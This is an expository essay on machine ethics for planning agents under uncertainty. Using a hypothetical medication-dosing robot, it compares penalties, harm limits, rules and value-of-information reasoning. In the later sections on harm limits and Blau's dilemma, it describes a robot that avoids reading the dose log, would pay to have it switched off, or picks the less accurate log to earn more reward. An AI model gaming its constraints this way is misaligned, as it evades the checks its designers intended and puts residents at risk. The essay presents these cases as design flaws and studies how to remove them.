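The robot's starting belief of 0.1 is itself a statistic about other people. Suppose the residents fall into two equally large groups by diagnosis. Those in group A have already had their dose 5% of the time and those in group B 15% of the time. If the robot has no log to read, it can use the separate rates or the overall average:

| Starting belief | Group A | Group B |
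|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | Give (4.5) | Withhold (-1.7) |
| Average of 0.1 for everyone | Give (4.5) | Give (-6.5) |

An evidentialist would use the separate rates, and doing so protects group B here, because treating everyone alike lowers that group's expected score from -1.7 to -6.5. But 85% of the time, a resident in group B has not had the dose and goes without it because of what others with the same diagnosis do. Basu and others who worry about such inferences could say this resident has a reasonable complaint, even though the statistic is accurate.

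Checking whether the resident has taken the medicine largely removes the conflict. Both groups' rates lie between 0.013 and 0.52, and within this range a single reading determines the robot's action. The robot withholds the medicine after a reading of "taken" and gives it after "not taken", whichever group the resident belongs to. Group membership affects the action only when the robot has no evidence about the individual or when the rates fall outside this range.

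The statistic may also be unreliable. If staff watch group B more closely, they will record more self-given doses there even if both groups behave alike, and a robot that then checks group B more often will add to the imbalance. Every resident also belongs to many groups, by age, diagnosis, medicine and care home. The rates in these groups may differ, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group's rate to start from.

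A designer can limit the influence of any group's rate by letting the resident's own record gradually outweigh it. For instance, the robot could treat the 15% rate as 3 self-given doses in 20 days of the resident's own history, and add each new day's pill count. After nine days without a self-given dose, the estimate is $3/29$, or about 0.103. The robot would then give this resident the medicine even without a log.

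## Building in the moral requirement as a reward, a limit or a rule

When the dosing robot believes there is a 0.5 probability that the resident has already had the dose, it withholds the medicine only because its reward includes a large loss for a double dose. A designer could instead build in the same requirement by capping the probability of a double dose or by writing a rule against it. If the robot could see whether the resident had already had the dose, a large penalty and a ban would have the same effect. When it can't see this, the penalty still lets it give the medicine if the risk is low enough, but the ban stops it from giving anyone their medicine.

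### Penalties in the reward

A penalty expresses harm as a negative number and adds it to the reward. Let $R_{\text{task}}(s,a)$ be the reward for the task alone, $C(s,a)$ the amount of harm that action $a$ does in state $s$, and $\lambda$ the penalty for each unit of harm. The expected reward of an action at belief $b$ is then

$$r(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\bigl[R_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \lambda\,C(s,a)\bigr]$$

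The dosing robot's rewards already have this form. If any dose it gives earns 10 points and a double dose counts as one unit of harm, a $\lambda$ of 110 gives a double dose the same reward of -100 as before.

The penalty sets how much reward offsets a given risk of harm, so the agent will accept any risk if the gain is large enough. Suppose the care home finds that the robot withholds too many doses and raises the reward for giving one from 10 to 20, leaving $\lambda$ at 110. A robot that can't check now gives the medicine whenever its belief is below $22/112$, or about 0.196, instead of 0.107. It will accept nearly twice the risk of causing a double dose, even though nobody decided that a double dose had become less serious.

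Work on driving has made the harm term more detailed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) presents EthicAR, which trains a driving agent with a risk cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. The paper criticises earlier methods for relying on pre-defined rankings, hand-tuned parameters or fixed weights, which may not suit varied real traffic. But any formula that combines probability and severity still involves a trade-off between them. If a designer multiplies them, and rates a death at severity 100 and a bruise at 1, a 0.1% chance of killing someone counts the same as a 10% chance of bruising them.

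A penalty of this kind also depends on which road users the car's model includes. A car can estimate the probability of hitting a detected pedestrian from their position and speed, but it can't do this for a child hidden behind a double-parked SUV, like the one in Santa Monica. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a child is about to run out, a 50% chance that the car would then hit the child at its current speed, and a severity of 100. The expected penalty for passing the SUV at that speed is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.5$. If the car adds up penalties only for the road users it has detected, it will calculate zero, however high the designer sets the severity. The model's hidden state has to include the possible child, as in Thornton's crosswalk model, for the penalty to slow the car down before the child comes into view.

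### A limit checked once

A harm limit keeps harm apart from the reward. In a constrained POMDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm stays within a limit $\hat{c}$:

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(b_0) \le \hat{c}$$

Here $V_R^\pi(b_0)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ from the starting belief, and $V_C^\pi(b_0)$ is the expected total harm. Raising the reward for a delivered dose can no longer push the expected harm above $\hat{c}$. However, the limit applies only to the harm expected at the start, before the agent has observed anything.

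*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters with the example of a rover in a cave. The rover can take tunnel A, which has the higher expected reward but a 50% chance of being rocky, or tunnel B, which is certain to be clear. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, which counts as a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor that detects whether tunnel A is rocky is right 80% of the time.

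If the sensor reports rocks, the rover's belief that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering it is 8. If the sensor reports no rocks, the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so entering tunnel A whatever the sensor reports has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$, exactly the limit. In a simplified version with numerical rewards, this policy scores 12, while committing to tunnel B at the start scores 10. The best policy in the constrained POMDP is therefore to enter tunnel A every time. In half of the runs, the rover enters tunnel A after a report of rocks, when the expected cost is well above the limit, even though it still has an alternative within the limit.

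Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The policy satisfies the constraint as written, so this isn't a programming error. The low risk in the runs where the sensor reports no rocks offsets the high risk in the others. That may be tolerable for a rover's wheels, but it is harder to defend when different people bear the risks.

The dosing robot behaves in the same way if its designer takes harm out of the reward. Suppose it earns 10 points for any dose it gives, including a second one, and still loses 2 points for withholding a dose that the resident needed. The limit on the probability of a double dose is 0.15. The robot now sees the log before it acts, without losing points for checking it. Giving the medicine regardless of the reading scores 10 and causes a double dose 10% of the time, which is within the limit. The robot will therefore give the medicine even when the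 log reads "taken" and it believes the probability of a double dose is 0.5, more than three times the limit.

Lowering the limit doesn't necessarily fix this. With a limit of 0.05, the robot can no longer give the medicine every time. If it gives the medicine only after "not taken", the probability of a double dose is 0.01, which leaves 0.04 of the limit unused. Giving it after every "taken" reading as well would add 0.09, so the best policy is to give it after "taken" with a probability of $0.04/0.09$, or about 44%. As Ho and colleagues note, the best policy in a constrained POMDP may need to be random. But it would be unacceptable for a nurse to decide at random whether to give a medicine that the resident may well have already taken.

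The example also shows how close this kind of limit is to a penalty. After a "taken" reading, giving the medicine under a penalty $\lambda$ scores $10 - 0.5\lambda$, and withholding it scores -1. The two scores are equal when $\lambda$ is 22. The limit of 0.05 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 22, a fifth of the original 110, combined with a weighted random choice between the two tied actions.

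### A limit that holds at every belief

Ho and colleagues' remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP, in which the limit must hold again at every belief the agent reaches. After a history $h_t$ of $t$ actions and observations, the policy must satisfy

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\,V_C^\pi(b_t) \le \hat{c}$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the expected harm of the actions taken so far, and $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected harm from the agent's present belief onwards. The limit can be thought of as a budget that starts at $\hat{c}$. Each action uses up its expected harm, and no plan may exceed what is left. Low risk in some runs can't offset high risk in others, because the agent has to meet the condition in each run separately.

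In the cave, this rules out entering tunnel A after a report of rocks. For the dosing robot, it rules out giving the medicine at a belief of 0.5, because 0.5 is above 0.15. The robot gives the medicine after "not taken", withholds it after "taken", and scores $0.82 \times 10 + 0.18 \times (-1) = 8.02$, about two points less than when the limit is checked only at the start. The probability of a double dose falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The robot also no longer needs a coin, because Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies the recursive limit, at least one of the best such policies is not random.

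They compared the two kinds of limit in simulation, using an established algorithm for constrained POMDPs and a new one for the recursive version. A run broke the limit if its remaining budget fell below zero.

| Problem | Limit checked at the start: runs that broke it | Reward | Limit checked at every belief: runs that broke it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 10.00 |
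| Tiger problem with a limit on listening | 75% | -1.69 | 0% | -5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 4 rocks | 51% | 10.43 | 0% | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, 7 rocks | 41% | 11.98 | 0% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 8 rocks | 36% | 10.78 | 0% | 6.61 |
| Larger cave with three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 0% | 1.03 |

The recursive limit reduced the reward by less than 2% in one rock-sampling problem and by nearly 40% in the other two. Some of the loss may come from the new algorithm rather than the limit. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it made no difference, the new algorithm scored 15.3 on the problem with seven rocks after 1,000 seconds, and the older one scored 24.0. The new algorithm also isn't certain to finish on every problem.

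Keeping the ordinary constrained POMDP and replanning after each observation stopped the rover from breaking the limit in the simplified cave, but its average reward fell to 6.12. The rover first headed for tunnel A because it planned to go through it regardless of what the sensor reported. When the sensor reported rocks, the rover replanned and abandoned tunnel A, ending up with less than the 10 it could have had by choosing tunnel B at the start. In the larger cave, 31% of runs still broke the limit.

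The recursive limit still applies to expected harm, so the robot may cause a double dose without exceeding it. The designer also has to choose what period the limit covers. After a "not taken" reading, each dose uses up about 0.012 of the budget. If 0.15 is the budget for a whole month, the robot can give twelve doses and must then withhold the medicine until the month ends. If the budget resets every day, the robot never runs out, but at a risk of 0.01 a day it will cause between three and four double doses a year. The designer should work out the risk over a year as well as for each decision, because a limit that sounds strict for a single decision may allow a lot of harm over a year.

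A limit on one harm can also make another more likely. Suppose the designer adds a second limit of 0.15 on the probability of missing a needed dose. At a belief of 0.5, giving the medicine breaks one limit and withholding it breaks the other. A second, independent reading of the log would solve the problem, because it would move the belief to either 0.1 or 0.9, and in each case one of the two actions respects both limits. If no second source is available, no policy is acceptable, and the designer needs to have decided in advance what the robot should do, such as calling a nurse. (A limit can also give the robot a reason not to look at the log at all, a problem that belongs with the decision to look or ask.)

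### Principles that filter policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate morality from the task more completely. Their system has a model of the task, which contains nothing moral, and a moral principle $\rho$, which classifies each whole policy as moral or immoral. The planner then solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

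It finds the best policy for the task among the moral ones. Svegliato and colleagues give three examples of principles, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory:

- Divine command theory: the policy never takes an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- Prima facie duties: neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the total expected penalty must stay within a tolerance $\tau$.
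- Virtue ethics: in each state, the policy does something that a moral exemplar did in that state.

They tested these on a simulated car that drives across a city and sees whether pedestrian traffic on each road is light or heavy. The "price of morality" is the value the car loses by following the principle. On three routes, this price was between 15% and 20% when the car could not exceed the speed limit, and between 21% and 28% when it also had to stay below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. It was between 30% and 94% when the car imitated exemplars who avoided highways and crowded places, because this sometimes meant a long detour.

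In a user study, seven planning and robotics experts had to make the car meet a set of moral requirements, once by editing its reward and once by specifying duties and a tolerance. Every policy made by specifying duties met the requirements and was the best possible for the task, while most of those made by editing the reward were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Specifying duties also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. The study was small, and its main requirement, that the car should do certain risky things "at most once in expectation", was already in the form of a tolerance. Still, the results suggest that even experts find it difficult to make a system meet a particular moral requirement by adjusting its reward.

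The planner uses an MDP, so the car's state is always fully observable. Svegliato and colleagues mention that a POMDP could replace it, and they say the same in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), a shorter paper about a library robot. The change would affect each principle differently.

A ban on forbidden states would have to hold for every state that the agent considers possible. For an action $a$, a belief $b$ and a forbidden state $f$, it becomes

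$$\sum_s b(s)\,T(s,a,f) = 0$$

If the dosing robot could see the state, a ban on double doses would not lower its expected score, because the best policy for the task never causes one. Because the state is hidden, the robot can obey the ban only by always withholding the medicine. Under the original rewards, this lowers its expected score from 5.92 to -1.8, so the price of morality is 7.72. A designer could replace the zero in the ban with a small number, but the ban would then be a harm limit.

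The duties principle is already a limit. Its tolerance applies to the total penalty expected from the start, so with hidden states it becomes a constrained POMDP and has the same flaw as the rover's limit. Signs of this flaw appear even in the simulated city. With a tolerance of 9, the car drove its first road at normal or high speed "with some probability" when pedestrian traffic was light, and at normal speed when it was heavy, because the tolerance allowed some neglect. To stop the dosing robot from giving the medicine at a belief of 0.5, the designer would have to apply the tolerance at every belief.

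The virtue principle raises a different difficulty, because the exemplar may have known more than the agent does. Suppose a good nurse sees one resident take a pill and later withholds the medicine from them, but gives it to another resident, whom the nurse watched all morning and who hadn't taken it. A robot that didn't see either resident can't tell which of the nurse's actions to copy. Useful examples would show what good nurses do when they aren't sure, along with the evidence they had.

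Finding the best policy also becomes harder. Svegliato and colleagues turn their problem into a linear program with one variable for each pair of a state and an action. The variable is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. A POMDP would need a variable for each pair of a belief and an action, and there can be infinitely many beliefs.

### Rules in temporal logic

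Some moral rules concern the order of events, which makes them awkward to express as forbidden states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Never give a double dose" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{double}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". A designer could also require that once a resident has refused medicine, the robot does not give it until the resident agrees.

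Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, use LTL to build ethical constraints into a POMDP for a robot assistant in a medical clinic. They treat obligations and prohibitions as hard constraints, which the designer writes in LTL. Permissions are soft constraints and go into the reward, where they encourage or discourage behaviour to different degrees. A weak permission covers whatever no rule forbids, while a strong permission requires explicit approval and may create an exception to a rule. For the dosing robot, a doctor's order for a second dose would be a strong permission. The designer would also have to write this exception into the rule, because reward cannot make a policy acceptable if a hard constraint excludes it.

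To enforce an LTL rule, a program translates it into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one by one and tracks the rule's status. For a ban on double doses, the automaton could have three states: no dose today, one dose today, and rule broken. The planner combines the automaton with the POMDP, so each combined state records both the situation in the world and the status of the rule. It then searches for a policy that never reaches "rule broken".

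Xiao and colleagues describe compliance with hard constraints as guaranteed, but a robot can't always be certain of complying when states are hidden. The dosing robot doesn't know whether the resident took a dose before it arrived, so the automaton's state, "no dose today" or "one dose today", is hidden too. The clinic robot has a similar problem with location. It senses walls, hallways, doors and windows in four directions, and several places can produce the same readings. If a rule forbids one of two places that look alike, the robot can be certain of complying only if its history distinguishes them or it avoids both. Otherwise, the designer can require only a high probability of compliance. Belly and colleagues found that even checking whether any strategy exists that complies with probability 1 can be impossible in general.

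The way the robot learns also affects what an inspector can check. In *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments for complex tasks*, Li (2024) handles ethical constraints with a "model-free" method, in which the robot doesn't know how reliable its movements and sensors are. In *Model-free reinforcement learning for motion planning of autonomous agents with complex tasks*, Li, Cai and colleagues describe a method of this type for LTL tasks. It uses a neural network with a memory of past observations, and they tested it in simulated grid worlds, an office and a warehouse. Such a robot is useful when nobody can supply an observation model, but it has no explicit belief that an inspector could compare with a limit of 0.15. The inspector would have to run the robot many times to estimate how often it breaks a rule.

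### Rules about risks and beliefs

A rule can be stated in terms of probability. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes moral goals, which the agent should achieve as well as it can, from moral constraints. An agent respects a constraint if it follows a course of action along which it "remains sufficiently unlikely to violate the constraint". A filter removes any action that is too risky, and the agent chooses among the rest. If two obligations conflict, a ranking of the agent's reasons, rather than the reward, determines which takes priority. The ranking may be incomplete, which would leave some conflicts unresolved.

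*Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) lets users state requirements as conditions on the agent's belief. The user supplies a template with adjustable numbers, and the planner finds good values for them. A template for the dosing robot might be "Read the log, then give the medicine if the probability that the resident has had it is below $\theta$; otherwise withhold it." A care manager could understand and approve this rule without knowing how the robot calculates its policy.

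Bramblett and Srivastava prove that the expected cost of such a policy is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same over a range of $\theta$ values and then jumps. For example, after one reading the dosing robot's belief is either 0.012 or 0.5, so any $\theta$ between the two produces the same behaviour and the same score of 5.92 under the original rewards. With a lower $\theta$ the robot never gives the medicine and scores -2.8, and with a higher one it always does and scores -2. A disagreement about whether the threshold should be 0.05 or 0.3 may therefore make no difference for this robot, though it could for one with a more informative log.

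### Looking back from each outcome

A planner can also use a moral principle to compare policies. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson proposed for decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was justified given what was known at the time. Regret is justified only if another choice had a lower risk of violating a moral theory, so a bad outcome alone is not enough.

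The paper applies this to Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal Carla's. Suppose, to simplify, that Hal will certainly die without it, while Carla would probably survive the theft. Under a theory that counts both lives equally, stealing leads to no justified regret even if Carla dies, because not stealing carried a greater risk of a death. Under a theory that forbids theft, stealing leads to justified regret whatever happens to Carla. If the two theories rank equally, either choice is certain to end in justified regret, so people have to decide which theory takes priority.

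The planner handles uncertainty about what will happen next, but it works in an MDP, so it always knows the current state. A designer could apply the procedure to the dosing robot by treating the earlier dose as a chance event that the robot discovers only at the end. Suppose one theory condemns double doses, another condemns missed doses, and they rank equally. If the robot gives the medicine at once, there is a 10% chance of a double dose, and regret would then be justified because checking first would have reduced the risk. If it checks first, there is a 1% chance of a double dose and a 9% chance of a missed one. Regret is justified in both cases, because withholding at once would have avoided the double dose and giving at once would have avoided the missed one. The two policies therefore have the same 10% chance of justified regret, although a double dose is far worse than a missed one.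 The designer can break the tie by ranking the ban on double doses higher, but the robot would then always withhold the medicine. It would be better to use a single theory that weighs the two harms, which brings back the exchange rate used in a penalty.

### Matching the method to the requirement

A penalty is the natural choice when harm and benefit fall on the same person and people broadly agree on how they compare. Missed and double doses both affect the resident, and weighing them against each other is a normal part of medicine. A penalty also discourages small risks. With only a 15% limit on the chance of a double dose, the robot will choose a 14% chance over a 1% chance if doing so brings slightly more reward.

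A limit protects people better than a penalty does when others would gain by putting them at risk. If the care home doubles the reward for a delivered dose, a penalty alone would let the robot give the medicine at any belief up to 0.196, but a limit that holds at every belief would stop it at 0.15. The limit should hold at every belief unless people are willing to defend the policy to whoever turns out to bear the highest risk.

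Both methods depend on the robot's belief being accurate. The robot that wrongly starts from 0.01 raises its belief to only 0.083 after a "taken" reading, so it gives the medicine under a limit of 0.15, just as it does under the original penalty.

A rule about what the robot has observed can prevent this mistake: "After a 'taken' reading, do not give the medicine unless a nurse confirms that it is needed." The robot can always tell whether it is obeying this rule, even though it can't see whether the resident has had the dose, and an inspector can check its compliance from the records. The other two methods are still needed. If a resident's starting probability is 0.6, a "not taken" reading lowers the robot's belief that the resident has had the dose to 0.143. Both the rule and the limit then allow the robot to give the medicine, and only the penalty makes it withhold the dose. The rule also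 depends on a nurse being available. If residents have had their dose on 10% of days, the log will wrongly read "taken" on about 9% of all days, and on each of those days a resident who needs the medicine will have to wait for a nurse.

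## Deciding when to look or ask before acting

Penalties and harm limits apply to what the dosing robot believes when it acts, and the robot can change that belief by reading the log first. Each reading deducts one point, so the designer needs to know when the information is worth more than that. The designer must also make sure the moral requirement doesn't give the robot a reason to avoid reading the log.

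### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from observing before acting, compared with acting at once. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define it for a POMDP in a way that amounts to

$$VOI(b) = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,V(b^o) - V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected score of the best plan at belief $b$, and $b^o$ is the belief after observing $o$. The formula does not subtract the score lost by observing, so the result is the largest loss worth accepting to observe.

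If the dosing robot can't read the log, its best action at a belief of 0.1 is to give the medicine, which scores -1. If it reads the log, it finds "not taken" with probability 0.82, and giving the medicine then scores about 8.66. It finds "taken" with probability 0.18, and withholding the medicine then scores -1. Reading first therefore scores $0.82 \times 8.66 + 0.18 \times (-1) = 6.92$ before the fee and 5.92 after it. Before the fee, the reading is worth $6.92 - (-1) = 7.92$. Reading a perfect log would score 9, so no information about the dose can be worth more than $9 - (-1) = 10$.

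The value of a single reading depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Probability that the dose was taken | Best action without the log | Value of one reading | Worth one point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Give (8.9) | 0 | No |
| 0.05 | Give (4.5) | 3.36 | Yes |
| 0.1 | Give (-1) | 7.92 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Withhold (-1.4) | 4.56 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Withhold (-1) | 0.4 | No |
| 0.6 | Withhold (-0.8) | 0 | No |

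A reading is most valuable when the robot's belief that the dose was taken is at the threshold of 0.107, where giving and withholding score the same. One reading is worth little at 0.5, even though the robot is least certain about the dose there. If the reading is "taken", the robot withholds the medicine, as it would have done anyway. If it is "not taken", the belief falls only to 0.1, where giving scores just 0.8 more than withholding. One reading is worth its fee when the belief is between about 0.024 and 0.47.

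For a single agent that maximises expected reward, the value of information is never negative. Let $\pi$ be the best plan at belief $b$. Then

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,V(b^o) \;\ge\; \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,V^\pi(b^o) \;=\; V^\pi(b) \;=\; V(b)$$

The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore the observation and follow $\pi$, so the best plan after each observation scores at least as high as $\pi$. The next step holds because the possible new beliefs average out to the old one (for the robot, $0.82 \times 0.012 + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.1$), and a fixed plan's score averages the same way. The last step holds because $\pi$ was the best plan at $b$.

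### What the proof assumes

Abel and colleagues say that an agent in their ethical POMDP "cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information". Their agent has a fixed objective, unlike Armstrong's in Cake or Death, so the claim follows from the proof above, but only if the agent meets the proof's other conditions.

One condition is that the agent makes the best use of what it learns. In *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019) study the upkeep of structures such as port decks. They prove that inspections and sensors can lower but never raise the long-term cost of the optimal policy, before counting the cost of the information itself. They add that this need not be true of the locally optimal policies engineers typically use.

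Extra information can lower the dosing robot's score if the robot acts on whichever state is more likely. Suppose it puts the probability that the resident has had the dose at 0.6. Without the log, it withholds the medicine and scores -0.8 on average. If it can read the log without penalty, it gives the medicine whenever the log shows "not taken", even though the probability that the resident has had the dose is then still 0.143, and its average score falls to -2.48.

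The agent's model must also be correct. If the log is no better than a coin toss but the robot's model puts its accuracy at 90%, reading the log lowers the robot's score from -1 to -1.4, even if reading it carries no penalty.

The proof also assumes that knowing something is neither good nor bad in itself, which is often false of people. Ethics Unwrapped's *Deliberate Ignorance and Moral Wiggle Room* gives the example of someone with a family history of an untreatable, fatal disease who declines a test for it, believing they will be happier not knowing. A robot that helps such a person has to count the harm of telling them the result, even if the result would improve its decisions.

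### How a harm limit can reward ignorance

A harm limit can invalidate the first step of the proof by forbidding the agent to ignore what it has learned. An example is the version of the dosing robot that earns 10 points for any dose it gives and has a limit of 0.15 on the probability of a double dose at every belief. The following calculation uses invented figures for illustration.

If the robot doesn't read the log, its belief is 0.1, so giving the medicine is within the limit and scores 10. If it reads the log with no deduction from its score, it has to withhold the medicine when the entry is "taken", and its average score is the 8.02 calculated earlier. Reading the log therefore has a value of -1.98, so the robot will leave it unread and would even give up a point to have it switched off. The probability of a double dose is then 0.1, whereas reading the log would have reduced it to 0.01.

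A stricter limit moves the problem to residents with lower starting probabilities. With a limit of 0.05, the robot can't give the medicine at a belief of 0.1 without reading the log, so it has a strong reason to read it. But for a resident with a starting probability of 0.04, giving the medicine at once is within the limit and scores 10, while reading the log first scores 8.49.

A limit checked only at the start avoids the problem, since the robot may ignore a "taken" reading and still score 10, but it has the flaw Ho and colleagues found with their rover. The robot also needs to remember how much risk its plan allowed after each reading, or it will depart from that plan when it replans. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) shows that adding this changing allowance to the state makes step-by-step planning consistent again.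 This makes the original plan easier to carry out but does not protect the resident whose log reads "taken".

### Blau's dilemma

Researchers in operations research came across this problem in the 1970s. They were studying chance-constrained programming, which looks for the best plan subject to a cap on the probability that something goes wrong. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which

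$$0 > EVSI > EVPI$$

EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as a survey or an imperfect test, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Both were negative in the example, and EVPI was lower than EVSI.

The dosing robot example can produce the same ordering. Suppose the robot's log misses half the doses that residents take themselves but never records one they didn't take. The robot withholds the medicine only after a "taken" reading, which happens 5% of the time, and scores 9.5. It scores 9 with a perfect log and 10 with no log, so the imperfect log is worth -0.5 and the perfect one -1. A more accurate log lowers the score because the robot recognises more of the residents who have had their dose, and the limit then stops it from earning 10 points.

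Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They separated the dilemma into two parts, the negative values and the fact that perfect information was worth less than a sample. They treated it as something Blau *believed* to be a dilemma, and complained that he had only sketched his wider objections about the contrast between Bayesian and classical statistics.

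The dispute resumed after *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) took a Bayesian approach to the value of samples. LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objected that Jagannathan had changed the problem by introducing a utility function. Information behaves normally in the new problem, but that doesn't refute Blau's example. Jagannathan's own *Response* (1987) offered a counterexample and argued that LaValle's claim rested on a misstated result. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

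LaValle's distinction matters to a designer whether or not his technical claim is right. At a belief of 0.12, a robot with a limit of 0.15 may give the medicine, while a robot with the original penalty withholds it. Replacing the limit with a penalty can remove the robot's reason to avoid information, but it also changes how the robot behaves, so whoever approved the limit needs to approve the penalty too.

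### The duty to inform oneself

The robot that doesn't read the log still meets its harm limit. Moral theories that base duties on what a person believes have a similar problem. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that these subjective deontological theories, such as those of H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, can't properly require people to gather information before acting.

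Swenson (2016) sets out Smith's main example in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*. Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay off one employee. Justice requires her to choose the one she believes is least productive or, if she doesn't know who that is, the most recent hire, Max. She has no idea who is least productive but could easily find out, and intuitively she ought to.

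It is difficult to explain why Claire should investigate. If she does, she will have a duty to lay off whoever turns out to be least productive. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. The first duty is weightier, but Smith denies that people have a reason to take on weightier duties just to fulfil them. Suppose Devon can promise to look after Kate's cat or Fred's goldfish, and someone equally competent will step in if he declines either request. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. Smith concludes that violating a duty one has created has negative value, but fulfilling it has no positive value. Since Claire will do her duty whether or not she investigates, both options score zero, and nothing requires her to investigate.

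A moral theory could add a separate duty to gather information. Smith objects that the proposed duties give poor advice, give too little detail or have no rationale.

Swenson accepts the point about promises but thinks Claire's case is different. An employer who can't afford a living wage but pays as close to one as possible does nothing wrong, yet still falls short of an ideal. Claire also falls short of an ideal if she lays off Max in ignorance, whereas Devon keeps all his promises whichever pet he chooses. When ideals conflict, Swenson gives priority to the more significant one. Daisy, for example, has a seriously ill daughter and ought to find out which clinic is best, even though she will then have to travel there and break a promise to give a lecture.

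This explains the verdicts, but a designer couldn't calculate much from it. Lee-Stronach (2020) prefers to use the value of information in *The Problem of Ignorance*. In his version of the case, laying off the less productive employee scores 0 and laying off the other scores about -1. The manager thinks each employee is about equally likely to be the less productive one, so acting now has an expected score of about -0.5. An investigation that is 99% accurate raises the expected score to about -0.01. The manager therefore ought to investigate, even without believing outright that this will lead to a better result.

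Lee-Stronach also allows for a manager whose evidence is too weak to support an exact probability. If the probability lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, acting now scores between -0.4 and -0.6, which is still much worse than investigating. The same reasoning applies to a designer who knows only that between 5% and 30% of residents have already had their dose. Checking is best throughout that range, so the robot doesn't need a more precise figure to decide whether to check.

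His answer works because laying off the wrong person scores -1 even when the manager has no idea who the right person is. Smith's defenders could object that a theory on which duties depend only on beliefs cannot assign that score. For machines, the objection seems to count against the purely belief-based requirement. A harm limit on the robot's belief gives the robot no reason to look, just as Claire's duties give her none, whereas a reward that depends on whether the resident had really taken the medicine does.

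### Removing the advantage of ignorance

A designer can keep the harm limit and also penalize double doses in the reward. If the penalty is $\lambda$, a robot that can't check would rather withhold the medicine once its belief exceeds $12/(\lambda+2)$. With $\lambda = 78$, this threshold is exactly 0.15. At that penalty or a higher one, such as the original 110, the limit forbids only what the robot would already avoid, so a free reading can never lower its score.

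This protection depends on the other rewards staying the same. Suppose the care home doubles the reward for giving a dose, from 10 to 20. At a belief of 0.02, giving the medicine at once then scores 17.8. If the robot read the log first and got a "taken" reading, its belief would rise to about 0.155, just above the limit, and it would have to withhold the dose even though giving it has the higher expected reward. Reading the log first therefore scores only 17.26, even if reading carries no penalty.

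Another remedy is a rule that the robot must read the log before giving any medicine. An inspector can easily check compliance, but Smith's complaint about freestanding duties applies, because at a belief of 0.01 the robot would lose a point for a reading that couldn't change what it does. The rule must also specify which log to read. If it requires only "a check", a robot that earns points for every dose will choose the log that misses half the doses, because it scores 9.5 with that log and 8.02 with the more informative one.

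A rule could instead require the robot to gain a certain amount of information. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) adds information gain to the reward and allows probabilistic constraints on general functions of the belief. A designer might use such a constraint to require that a plan will probably reduce the robot's uncertainty by some minimum. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. But entropy doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. Reading the log reduces the robot's uncertainty about the dose by 0.21 bits on average. Finding out which of two equally likely nurses is on duty provides a full bit, but doesn't help the robot decide whether to give the medicine.

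The designer could also apply the limit to the beliefs the robot might hold if it checked the log first. The robot could then skip the check only if giving the medicine would be within the limit after every possible reading. If the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the medicine having already been taken, a "taken" reading would raise that to 0.5, so the robot must read the log or withhold the medicine. If the initial probability is 0.01, a "taken" reading would raise it only to 0.083, so the robot may give the medicine at once.

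This version repairs the proof because any action the robot may take without checking is also permitted after every possible reading, so the robot can always ignore the reading and do no worse. This version also addresses part of Smith's complaint, because it requires a check only when the result could rule out the action.

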